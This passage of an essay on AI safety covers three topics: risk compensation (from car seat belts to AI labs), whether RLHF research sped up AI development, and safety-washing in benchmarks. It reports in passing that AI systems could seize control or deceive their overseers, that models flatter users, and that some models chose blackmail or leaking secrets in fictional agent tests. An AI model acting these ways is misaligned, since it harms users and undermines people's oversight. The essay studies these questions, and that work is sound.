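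The 10 per cent group gives the critics slightly more support, since its players chose Unsafe about 8 percentage points more often than players in the other two groups. However, the researchers added this group after seeing their first results, and 69 per cent of its players were from South Africa, compared with 23 and 43 per cent in the other groups. When the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the difference was no longer statistically significant. Taken at face value, the difference means that players' riskier choices offset about 3 per cent of the reduction in risk between the 60 and 10 per cent groups. The design also ruled out a large offset, because even players who always chose Unsafe would have offset only 16 per cent of the reduction.

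Players seem to have paid more attention to each other. In an analysis the researchers had not planned, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead cut the leader's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. When the leader had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, a bigger lead went with slightly higher odds of choosing Unsafe again. In the planned analysis, neither the rival's last move nor the players' positions quite reached the usual threshold for statistical significance.

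The experiment therefore offers little support for the claim that lower risk makes competitors race harder. The results fit better with a race in which each side copies the other's recklessness. But every group faced the same kind of rival and the same prize, so the results can't show how much competition adds to the danger.

### Car safety

The Peltzman effect is named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who in 1975 studied the safety features that the US government began requiring in cars during the 1960s. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) lists them as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual brakes and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 per cent higher without such features, but Peltzman estimated that the death rate would have been the same without the rules. Fewer car occupants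 died, but more pedestrians and motorcyclists did. He suggested that drivers who felt protected in a crash drove more aggressively.

Other researchers soon challenged the result. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) argued that data Peltzman had left out showed that the standards saved lives. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some riskier driving, but much too little to cancel the engineering gains. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) applied Peltzman's own model to richer data and found little or no offset. Peltzman told Chicago Booth Review (2016) that his study was "a primitive piece of work" and that he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the basic theory and says his critics dispute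 only the size of the effect.

Seat belt laws allow a better test, because US states adopted them at different times. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that wearing belts reduces total road deaths, though by less than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it makes drivers careless. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2023) links laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt to 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among people in vehicles. That figure excludes the pedestrians and motorcyclists whom, in Peltzman's account, better-protected drivers endanger. But in state data from 1985 to 2002, deaths among people outside cars did not rise with belt use, and may have fallen.

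Few people doubt that drivers adjust to danger somewhat. The economist David Henderson recalls on Econlib that he slowed from 65–70 miles an hour to 55 while his daughter took off her seat belt to fetch a book. Responses like this can be real but too small to show up in national statistics. They can also be slow. *Notes on risk compensation*, the essay that models a single lab choosing its own speed, points out that drivers may need years to notice that their cars have become safer.

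The share of a safety gain that people cancel by taking more risk varies from case to case. A review of road safety research by Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid (2006), a Flemish research centre, concludes that changes in behaviour "sometimes" offset the intended effects. It includes an index by the safety researcher James Hedlund, who expects people to compensate more when they notice a safety measure, feel its effects, have something to gain by changing their behaviour and are free to change it. Cyclists notice their helmets but gain little from riding recklessly. Of 23 studies of bicycle helmets, 18 found no evidence that wearing one is linked to riskier behaviour, and the only two that clearly found such a link came from the same laboratory.

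### Racing drivers and face masks

Racing drivers have far more to gain from taking risks. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, and found strong evidence that drivers became more reckless as their cars got safer. Sobel explained in Insurance Journal's *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007) that NASCAR is useful to study because researchers can watch the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as car safety improves.

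Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, examined a rule that made NASCAR drivers wear a head and neck restraint. Serious injuries to drivers almost disappeared, but accidents increased, and spectators and pit crews were in greater danger. Data from 662 NASCAR races between 1994 and 2013 suggest that a 10 per cent improvement in driver safety increases recklessness by up to 3.8 per cent. If injuries rise in proportion to recklessness, this offsets at most about a third of the safety gain. The offset was larger in Formula One, where Potter (2011), in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average.

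*Notes on risk compensation* explains the contrast between racing and ordinary driving by how much people give up for safety. A commuter would gain little by driving as if crashes were impossible, but a racing driver who goes slightly faster may win.

Masks are a useful comparison because they protect other people as well as the wearer. *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used phone location data to compare behaviour before and after US states and counties required masks. After the mandates, people spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes a day at home and went to restaurants more often. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether transmission rose or fell overall. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people came closer to someone in a mask, but that the closer distance offset at most part of the mask's protection.

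### Energy use

When energy efficiency improves, people often use more energy, and economists call the share of the expected saving lost this way the rebound. At 100 per cent, greater efficiency saves no energy, and anything higher is the Jevons effect. Steve Sorrell's *The Rebound Effect* (2007), written for the UK Energy Research Centre, put the rebound for heating, cooling and driving in rich countries at less than 30 per cent, counting only greater use of the same service. People also spend the money they save on other things that take energy to produce, and cheaper energy services help the whole economy grow. *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 33 studies that tried to include all of these effects and concluded that the total rebound may be more than half of the expected saving. Only a minority of such estimates exceed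 100 per cent. The estimates depend on economic models, since nobody can observe the same economy without the improvement.

Researchers have occasionally measured a rise in energy use directly. Between 2009 and 2012, Mexico helped 1.9 million households replace old refrigerators and air conditioners with efficient ones. Using electricity bills, Davis, Fuchs and Gertler found in *Cash for Coolers* (2014) that households with new refrigerators used 8 per cent less electricity, about a quarter of the predicted saving, while those with new air conditioners used more than before. Refrigerators run all day regardless of efficiency, but many families would run an air conditioner longer if they could afford to.

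Demand for AI is probably more like demand for air conditioning, because customers keep finding new uses for AI. The energy evidence therefore makes it plausible that more useful AI increases total spending on computing, but it is weak evidence about how developers respond to danger.

### How AI companies differ from drivers

AI companies resemble racing teams more than commuters, since a small lead can be worth a great deal to them. That alone suggests they would offset more of a safety gain by taking extra risks than ordinary drivers do. But a racing driver who takes more risks in a safer car must have been holding back before, and AI companies may not be holding back yet. *Notes on risk compensation* says there is a good chance that they will later, so compensation could be small for today's chatbots and much larger for the systems that superalignment researchers have in mind.

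The effect of a safety measure also depends on whom it protects. A neck restraint protects a racing driver but not the pit crew, so extra crashes leave the crew worse off. A method that stops an AI system from seizing control protects everyone, including people who never chose to take the risk, and some of that benefit would remain if developers became somewhat bolder. Training that only prevents a chatbot from embarrassing its maker is more like the neck restraint, because it protects the company but leaves outsiders exposed to the risks of whatever the company builds next.

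The laboratory game had no bystanders, and only the winner could suffer a setback, so a worried player could avoid the danger by letting the rival win. An AI company can't avoid the danger this way if a rival's system could kill everyone, so it has less reason to drop out of the race.

There are also very few AI companies at the frontier, so averages from millions of drivers are a poor guide to what they will do. Suppose five companies each have a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a new method halves that chance. Four of them carry on as before, but the fifth decides that the problem is solved and takes enough extra risk to raise its own chance to 10 per cent. The chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe then rises from 9.6 to 13.5 per cent.

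Road researchers can debate the size of the Peltzman effect using decades of data on deaths, and governments can change a rule that backfires. A catastrophe that ended human control over AI would happen only once. Until then, companies would have to judge their safety from tests and minor failures, and nobody could check afterwards whether the extra risks they took had outweighed their safety gains.

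## Whether alignment research has sped up AI development

RLHF is the best-documented case of an alignment technique becoming a commercial success, so it is the main historical test of whether alignment research speeds up AI. People who argue about it often confuse three questions. The first is whether RLHF made chatbots better, which it clearly did. The second is how much it sped up AI progress. Estimates start at a few days, and nobody has a reliable way to check them. The third is whether the speedup did harm, and some of the researchers responsible for it think it may have helped.

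### From simulated robots to ChatGPT

Paul Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) explains why he did some of the early work. He expected simple human feedback to fail eventually, because consequences are hard to judge and a system might behave well only until it could overpower its overseers. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI assistants help people evaluate harder tasks. But most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought even the simple version needed too much expensive human labour, so he set out to show it was practical.

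Christiano joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. His manager, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use feedback from real people instead of simulated feedback. Their first project trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Geoffrey Irving, who arrived that year hoping to move on to debate between AI systems, built a larger team that got reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) working on language models by 2019. When Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Jan Leike succeeded him in 2021.

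OpenAI's alignment team then applied RLHF to GPT-3, in a project described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The contractors also ranked answers in sets of four to nine, and these rankings supplied the human preferences for RLHF. OpenAI called the result InstructGPT.

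Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, discusses WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, in *What just happened?* (2026). John Schulman, who had co-written an early paper on AI safety, was working on the model in 2021. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders, who all cared about alignment, joined the project. A commenter who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team at the time recalls telling everyone involved that the honesty argument was bad.

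According to Ngo, ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code along with ideas from InstructGPT, and a researcher on the team described it to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". This account relies on Ngo's memory and one unnamed colleague. He does not remember whether the ChatGPT team defended the launch on safety grounds.

Safety researchers did similar work at other companies. At DeepMind, Irving helped start Gopher, the company's first large language model, and led the work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI, and their first paper described building a general assistant so that they would have something to align. Ngo argues that in each case, researchers made AI more capable in the name of safety.

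Ngo blames the speed-up on how alignment researchers judged their own impact. They wanted their work to advance alignment more than capabilities, and it is easy to believe it does if you can choose your own assumption about what would have happened without you. Many assumed that somebody else would build the same thing anyway, but that person was most likely another alignment researcher at a rival company, who was assuming the same. Ngo calls the tendency to produce the opposite of one's stated goals "pessimization".

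In one of his examples, Ngo criticised Amodei for being unwilling to hold back a paper on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as developers make them larger. Ngo withdrew the criticism after commenters told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

### What RLHF did for the product

Critics often cite the finding that contractors preferred the answers of a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ngo uses this finding to dispute Christiano's claim that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo adds that the larger model had already had that kind of training, known as supervised fine-tuning.

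Ouyang and colleagues compared the small model with plain GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text from the internet. The small model had both imitated the contractors' answers and gone through RLHF, so the result doesn't show how much RLHF added.

In a different comparison from the same paper, both models had 175 billion parameters, and contractors preferred the one with RLHF to the one with only supervised fine-tuning about 73 per cent of the time. If RLHF had added nothing, the figure would have been about 50 per cent. Against plain GPT-3, the RLHF model won 85 per cent of the time. Christiano's claim that imitation "works nearly as well" is hard to reconcile with the 73 per cent figure, at least for the kinds of request that OpenAI's customers were making.

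Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out to Ngo that the models had been trained on the preferences of the same people who judged them. Ouyang and colleagues had partly checked for this by hiring a second group of contractors who supplied no training data. That group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first did, although both groups came from the same suppliers.

RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use. On tasks where the model was supposed to use only the text it was given, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But RLHF also lowered scores on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, a drop that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". They removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. These results fit Christiano's view that RLHF does not directly increase the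 abilities that make AI dangerous. He thinks it speeds up AI development mainly by making products more profitable.

Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. Ngo quotes him looking back on Sparrow: "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

### How much sooner?

A better product does not necessarily make later AI systems arrive much sooner. Christiano thinks ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, the public could talk to it directly, and it came out when few people had noticed how good language models had become. He argues that the rest would have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

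Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought developers would have found it much harder to write enough good conversations for a model to imitate, and to stop it saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. He also noted that no company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, and argued that if the method was obviously coming, somebody outside the alignment community would have been working on it.

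Habryka and Ngo both cite Sydney, Microsoft's badly behaved Bing chatbot, as an example of a product without RLHF. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the writer Gwern was guessing when he said Microsoft had not used RLHF. One reply to Habryka also pointed out that Sydney repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF did not. Microsoft may simply have trained it poorly.

Another commenter suggested that RLHF modestly improves a model's best answers but has a larger effect on how often it gives terrible ones. This would explain why Christiano saw only small gains in side-by-side comparisons while Habryka saw a large commercial effect, since a company deciding whether to release a chatbot to millions of people cares a great deal about its worst answers.

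Habryka and Christiano came closer to agreeing when they put numbers on the effect. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added the equivalent of $10 billion to investment in AI, which Christiano at first called unreasonable. But Habryka was assuming a total of $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, which would make ChatGPT's share 2 to 5 per cent, and Christiano said he could probably accept that. Another commenter thought the total was inflated and guessed about $50 billion for the major companies, in which case $10 billion would be 20 per cent.

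They still disagreed about the effect of the money. Habryka thought it went more directly into building advanced AI than most investment does, and that ChatGPT might also have started a race between Google and Microsoft. The estimates below are all rough guesses about different things.

| Who made the estimate | What they imagine removing from history | How much later AI would have advanced |
|---|---|---|
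| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's essay | The AI safety community's contribution to capabilities | At most 2–4 years |

Christiano's figure for his own work follows from his guess that he sped up progress by a few tenths of a per cent. For example, 0.3 per cent of four years is about four days. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, so his estimate for RLHF alone would be at least four to eight weeks.

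### One history and nothing to compare it with

Researchers cannot measure how far RLHF moved these dates because they cannot observe a world in which nobody developed it. Without RLHF, OpenAI might have released a chatbot trained on sample conversations in early 2023, and it might have become nearly as popular as ChatGPT. Alternatively, the chatbot might have insulted its testers, OpenAI might have canceled it, and Google and Microsoft might not have started racing until 2025. Both scenarios are consistent with what actually happened. ChatGPT's estimated 100 million users after two months show that its release was a major event, but not what would have happened without it.

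Christiano is confident that someone else would have used RLHF if he hadn't, and gives Schulman as an example of a researcher who would have built something as good. Habryka finds the example unconvincing because Schulman also cared about safety, and might have avoided RLHF if people had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Other companies are the closest comparison, but the teams at DeepMind and Anthropic don't settle whether others would have used RLHF anyway, since people who had worked on alignment at OpenAI led both.

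This overlap matters because a group can have a large effect even when each member has a small one. Suppose three teams of alignment researchers are each about a month from releasing a chatbot. If any one team quits, another releases its chatbot a month later, so each team alone moved the date by a month at most. But if all three quit and the next company needs two years, together they moved it by two years. Christiano's estimate of a few days and the commenter's upper limit of two to four years could therefore both be right.

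Anthropic reportedly had a usable chatbot before ChatGPT came out and chose not to release it. If so, another chatbot could soon have taken ChatGPT's place, but alignment researchers had built that one too.

One case also gives a little evidence about what happens when people hold an idea back. Some researchers outside the big companies knew about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, more than a year before it became common. They avoided publicising it because they feared speeding up AI. It spread anyway, and one of the people who had urged silence says in the comments on *What just happened?* that it is unclear whether keeping quiet made any difference. A prompting trick is much easier to rediscover than RLHF, which needed special infrastructure, paid contractors and several years of work, so holding back RLHF might have caused a longer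 delay.

### Slower now, faster later?

Even if RLHF sped up AI development, Christiano thinks the harm was small and may have been outweighed. His main reason is the overhang argument. If developers hold back one ingredient of AI progress while others, such as computer chips, keep improving, unused potential builds up, and AI improves abruptly when they stop.

For example, suppose chips improve on a fixed schedule. With early investment in AI, researchers can study realistically dangerous behaviour from 2028, and AI becomes capable of taking over in 2032. With late investment, those dates are 2031 and 2033. The delay postpones the danger by a year, but it cuts the period in which researchers can study advanced systems from four years to two. Christiano expects most of the useful safety work to happen in that period. He would also prefer that the first AI systems to transform society cost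 $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because developers would then have less room to increase their spending suddenly.

Ngo objects that people can use this argument to defend speeding up almost anything. Someone who improves algorithms assumes that a shortage of chips will limit progress later, while someone who attracts investment assumes that something else will. If safety researchers find reasons to speed up every input, nothing is left to slow progress. Ngo recalls that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued that faster progress on algorithms would reduce the overhang of computing power. Ngo later learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories.

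A more serious problem is that the example assumes chips improve on a fixed schedule, when in reality successful AI products bring in money for more chips. Ngo notes that AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of the growth in US real GDP in the first nine months of 2025. If ChatGPT helped to cause that boom, it led companies to build far more computing power as well as using up what was spare.

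He also thinks the argument conflicts with the growing belief among safety researchers that AI may soon improve its own software very quickly without needing more chips. A commenter replied that even this kind of improvement would be slower if it started when there were fewer chips. They called the slower pace very valuable, but said it had to be weighed against the downside of starting earlier. Another answered that rapid self-improvement now looks likely to coincide with the fastest growth in spending on hardware, which would make the earlier acceleration very badly timed. A third argued that the rush to build chips would have come whenever the race began, and would have been faster if the race had begun later.

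Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on scalable oversight and defends much of the early work on RLHF, says in the same discussion that the overhang arguments look bad or half-baked in retrospect. The investment boom gives him good reason to think so. The boom doesn't refute the arguments completely, since nobody knows how quickly a race that started later would have gone, but it makes them a weak excuse for having sped up AI development.

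### What the research gave in return

Christiano's stronger defence is that researchers needed RLHF to make progress on harder problems. Debate and similar proposals also train a model on expensive human judgements, so they use much of the same machinery. Building RLHF also let researchers see how the simple method fails instead of guessing. Marks adds that without RLHF as a baseline, nobody could tell whether an apparent success for debate came from the debating or just from the human feedback.

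Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI and a leading critic of this approach to alignment, praised a follow-up paper by Christiano's team. He liked that the team had expected its method to fail if they pushed a model too hard towards high scores, and had measured when it did. Ngo said that learning this made him somewhat more inclined to see the research as a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

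But work on the harder problems did not follow as quickly as Christiano had hoped. He had expected debate and related methods to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, and in his exchange with Habryka he says he underestimated the model size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up work did not go well even on GPT-3. He concedes that safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent those years on approaches that worked with smaller models. He considers this the best argument that his work had little positive impact.

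The claim that RLHF would have happened anyway is also in tension with the claim that developing it was valuable. If others would soon have done the same work, its developers deserve less blame for speeding up AI, but also less credit for what safety researchers learned from it. One commenter on Ngo's essay calls it "a kind of accounting fraud" to count only the good effects as one's own. Christiano can partly answer this, because safety researchers who do the work themselves gain practical experience they would not get from reading about it, though this is a smaller benefit than inventing the method.

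Marks thinks Ngo underrates what alignment work has achieved. Today's models could do a lot of damage and mostly do not try to. They usually write out their reasoning in words that people can read and monitor. They are also useful for some tasks that cannot be scored automatically, including parts of safety research. Ngo agrees that many things have gone better than expected but attributes most of this to luck.

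Another commenter discounts such benefits because companies have to fix faults that customers can see, and will do so sooner or later without help from safety researchers. On this view, fixing these faults early brings the next generation of AI closer without giving anyone more time to work on problems that do not hurt sales. One reply is that a fault can be obvious enough for a company to fix but not alarming enough to make governments pause AI development. Since the world may not stop to deal with the hard problems once they become visible, some early work may still be worth doing.

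Ngo does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he thinks such large effects are too hard to calculate. He charges that people who said they were protecting the world from AI ended up pushing it forward, and then defended themselves with arguments that nobody could check. He finds it telling that the original version of Christiano's defence, published about two months after ChatGPT, did not mention ChatGPT.

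This is a fair criticism of how confident the defenders were, but the same uncertainty limits Ngo's case. As one commenter told him, researchers who accept some acceleration in return for other benefits have failed by their own standards only if the harm from acceleration outweighed the benefits. Ngo can't show that it did without the kind of calculation he distrusts. Bad motives are also hard to prove from the outside. Christiano and Hilton both left OpenAI for a small organisation doing theoretical alignment research, which someone chasing money and prestige would not normally do.

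### When alignment is itself a capability

Nielsen's argument that alignment makes AI more useful applies to other methods too, so RLHF may not have been an unusual case. Interpretability, for example, can help engineers find out why a model fails at a task. Marks accepts much of this argument, saying that many of the most obvious problems with AI products are alignment problems and that progress on them will inevitably speed up commercialisation. But he thinks developers still compete mainly on how intelligent their models are, with alignment a secondary concern.

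Christiano is less worried by the RLHF research itself than by safety-minded people helping to train large language models. Irving's team had struggled to make models obey instructions, and Ngo quotes Irving recalling their answer: "let's just make the language models stronger." Amodei also justified building larger models partly by saying alignment research needed them. So even a technique with no commercial value can speed up AI development if researchers build more capable models to test it.

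The same concern applies more strongly to superalignment research. Scalable oversight is meant to help people judge work that they can't easily check. Companies also want this for commercial reasons, because they need to tell good work from bad to train models well on tasks like planning a business or writing a research paper. Ngo suspects that judging such work could be the next big bottleneck in AI capabilities. He expects oversight methods to become good enough to train present models on these tasks, but not good enough to control much more capable ones. If he is right, the commercial benefit will come first and the safety benefit may never come. He also worries about automated alignment research, because an AI that is good at it will probably be good at capabilities research too.

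His prediction about oversight is only a guess, and the research might still produce methods that keep working as models improve. But Marks's experience suggests that the overlap is real. He publishes less of his work than he used to, partly, he says, because some of it makes models more commercially valuable, so he would have to argue with colleagues at Anthropic who want to win the race or worry about helping competitors speed up. A company that keeps an alignment method secret denies its rivals a commercial advantage, but it also prevents them from using the method to make their own systems safer.

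## Safety-washing in benchmarks and in company promises

Because alignment research often helps sell AI, companies have a reason to present ordinary product work as safety research. Critics call this safety-washing, which means presenting work or a company as doing more for safety than it does. The cover objection depends partly on how common safety-washing is, since companies can falsely reassure the public only if they look more careful than they are.

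The word "safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing". In one example of greenwashing, hotels began asking guests in the 1960s to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment, which also cut the hotels' laundry bills. People working on AI ethics were talking about safety-washing by 2018, and a 2022 LessWrong post proposed the word to researchers who worry about human extinction.

A similar essay, *Beware safety-washing*, lists ways a company can safety-wash. It can pick whichever approach to safety is most convenient, or use "safety" to mean that its chatbot isn't hateful. It can also set up a safety team and show it off to journalists without giving it much power. The essay predicts that safety-washing will make researchers and the public lose track of which problems matter, and lead some people to take jobs at harmful companies by mistake. It also argues that a company already credited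 with being safe has less reason to do the real work.

People use "safety-washing" to describe three separate problems. Researchers can put a safety label on work that mainly makes AI more capable. Companies can report rising test scores as progress in safety when the scores mostly reflect capability. Companies can also promise safety measures that they don't deliver. The first two can be honest mistakes, but a company usually knows whether it has kept a promise.

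### Research with the wrong label

In 2022 a new company that trained models to use software tools called this work the safest path to general intelligence, apparently because it involved collecting feedback about what people prefer. By that standard, almost any product research would count as alignment research.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safetywashing* that people treat research by safety teams and famous safety researchers as safety research by default, even when they would see the same paper by other researchers as ordinary capabilities work. Researchers who apply for grants also have a reason to describe capabilities work in terms of safety.

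Sincere researchers can gradually come to mislabel their work too. A researcher worried about superintelligence has to experiment on present models, and may end up testing them for faults and monitoring their output, as a company's product team would. Companies would pay for much of this work anyway, so a charity that funds it as protection against extinction may be adding little.

One proposed remedy is a questionnaire in which authors explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Sceptics expect authors to fill it in just before the deadline, and point out that a determined author can connect almost any AI paper to safety. Defenders reply that a written claim gives critics something specific to challenge, whereas in conversation authors can adapt their claims to each funder.

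### How much of a safety score is capability?

Ren and colleagues looked for a more objective way to test whether models score higher on safety benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) simply because they are more capable.

They first gave each model a single score for general capability. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each test so that the average was 0 and the spread was equal. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weights that spread the models out as much as possible along one scale:

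capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z₁ is a model's rescaled result on the first test and w₁ is that test's weight. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights would always produce a larger spread. The resulting score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results, so models that did well on one test usually did well on the others. The scores ranged from 4.85 for the large model Mixtral 8x22B to −7.56 for a tiny version of Qwen.

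Ren and colleagues then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with the safest first, and compared this order with the order by capability. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which without ties is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. For example, if four models rank 1, 2, 3 and 4 for capability and 1, 2, 4 and 3 for safety, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 0.8, or 80 per cent. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are identical, and −100 per cent means that one is the reverse of the other.

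For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5 per cent. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. Ren and colleagues called any correlation below 40 per cent low.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
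| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Knowledge of everyday morality | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Hard science questions used in oversight research | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Questions on long texts used in oversight research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Fair decisions about people | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
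| Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not just telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. More capable models scored higher on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, but on the sycophancy test they were also more likely to repeat a user's preferred answer. A company that reported only the ETHICS score could make a larger model look more ethical without changing how the model behaves.

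Even the choice of formula can make capability look like safety. A well-calibrated model is right on 70 per cent of the answers to which it assigns 70 per cent confidence. Suppose one model always assigns 90 per cent confidence and is right 90 per cent of the time, while another always assigns 60 per cent and is right 60 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a popular measure in which lower is better, is 0.09 for the first and 0.24 for the second, because it adds p(1 − p) to the calibration error, where p is the chance of being right. Among chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

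Companies have made this kind of mistake. The BBQ benchmark tests models for social bias using ambiguous questions, and includes a second set with clear answers for comparison. Results on the clear questions have a 76.8 per cent correlation with capability, but Ren and colleagues report that Google DeepMind presented improvement on them as a safety result.

### What a correlation cannot show

A low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark a good test of safety. A test of whether models prefer odd numbers to even ones would probably have a low correlation too.

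An improvement can be real even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users get fewer wrong answers. But a company misleads people if it presents this as the result of safety research when it would have happened anyway. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave such problems to normal development and work on those that will persist or get worse. They also warn that total risk can rise while many safety scores improve, because more capable models know more about weapons.

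A correlation also cannot establish why two scores rise together. Companies that build the most capable models may also do the most safety training. Ren and colleagues have some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Among base models, which have not had the extra training given to chatbots, TruthfulQA scores still had a 69.7 per cent correlation with capability.

Ren and colleagues' most serious charge against superalignment research is that scalable oversight is "highly liable" to safety-washing, because results on GPQA and QuALITY mostly measure capability. Their figures don't support so strong a claim. Researchers use questions from these benchmarks to test whether a judge who can't answer them alone can do so with help from AI. A model's own score measures its capability, but the result of the experiment is how much the judge improves, and Ren and colleagues did not test whether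 that improvement correlates with capability. Their warning does apply to a company that reports a higher GPQA score as progress in oversight.

"Safetywashing" also concludes that alignment theory has been a counterproductive guide for safety research. The evidence for this is thin, because its tests of alignment were mainly benchmarks of which chatbot answers people prefer. Those benchmarks are weak evidence of whether a model would deceive its overseers. The analysis also left out transparency and hidden backdoors, which did not yet have well-established benchmarks.

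### Later tests of the benchmarks

Newer studies confirm part of the finding and make the rest less certain. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were more closely related to capability than to other benchmarks of the same property, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behaviour. The main results held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

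A model's score on the bias benchmark BBQ can depend on its reasoning ability as well as its bias. In one question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was more closely related to scores on reasoning tests than to scores on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish when they launch a model.

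Safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose also ranked models differently, so a company could choose the one on which its model does best. This does not prove that the benchmarks are badly made, because "bias" or "refusal" may cover several different things. The scoring method also mattered, since two benchmarks that used an AI judge tended to rank models more similarly than two meant to measure the same property.

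Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied benchmarks for AI agents, which act by themselves instead of only answering questions. One of these, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of an agent's behaviour and decide which are unsafe. Its main score, called F1, ignores how many safe records the model correctly accepts. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores

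F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69 without reading any of them. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

Wang and colleagues also show how easily a small sample can mislead. Among their first nine models, the ability to recognise safe behaviour correlated at 0.85 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Among 20 models, the correlation was only 0.16. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models, so their most extreme correlations are more trustworthy than their moderate ones.

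The relation between capability and safety also depends on what researchers measure. Across 21 models, those with more knowledge did better at ordinary tasks but were more likely to choose blackmail or leaking secrets in fictional scenarios. The link between knowledge and these harmful choices became much weaker when Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample to 40 models. These results don't support the claim that more capable models are generally safer or generally more dangerous. A company that wants credit for safety research should therefore show that its method improves a particular kind of behaviour at a given level of capability.

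### OpenAI's promise of computing power

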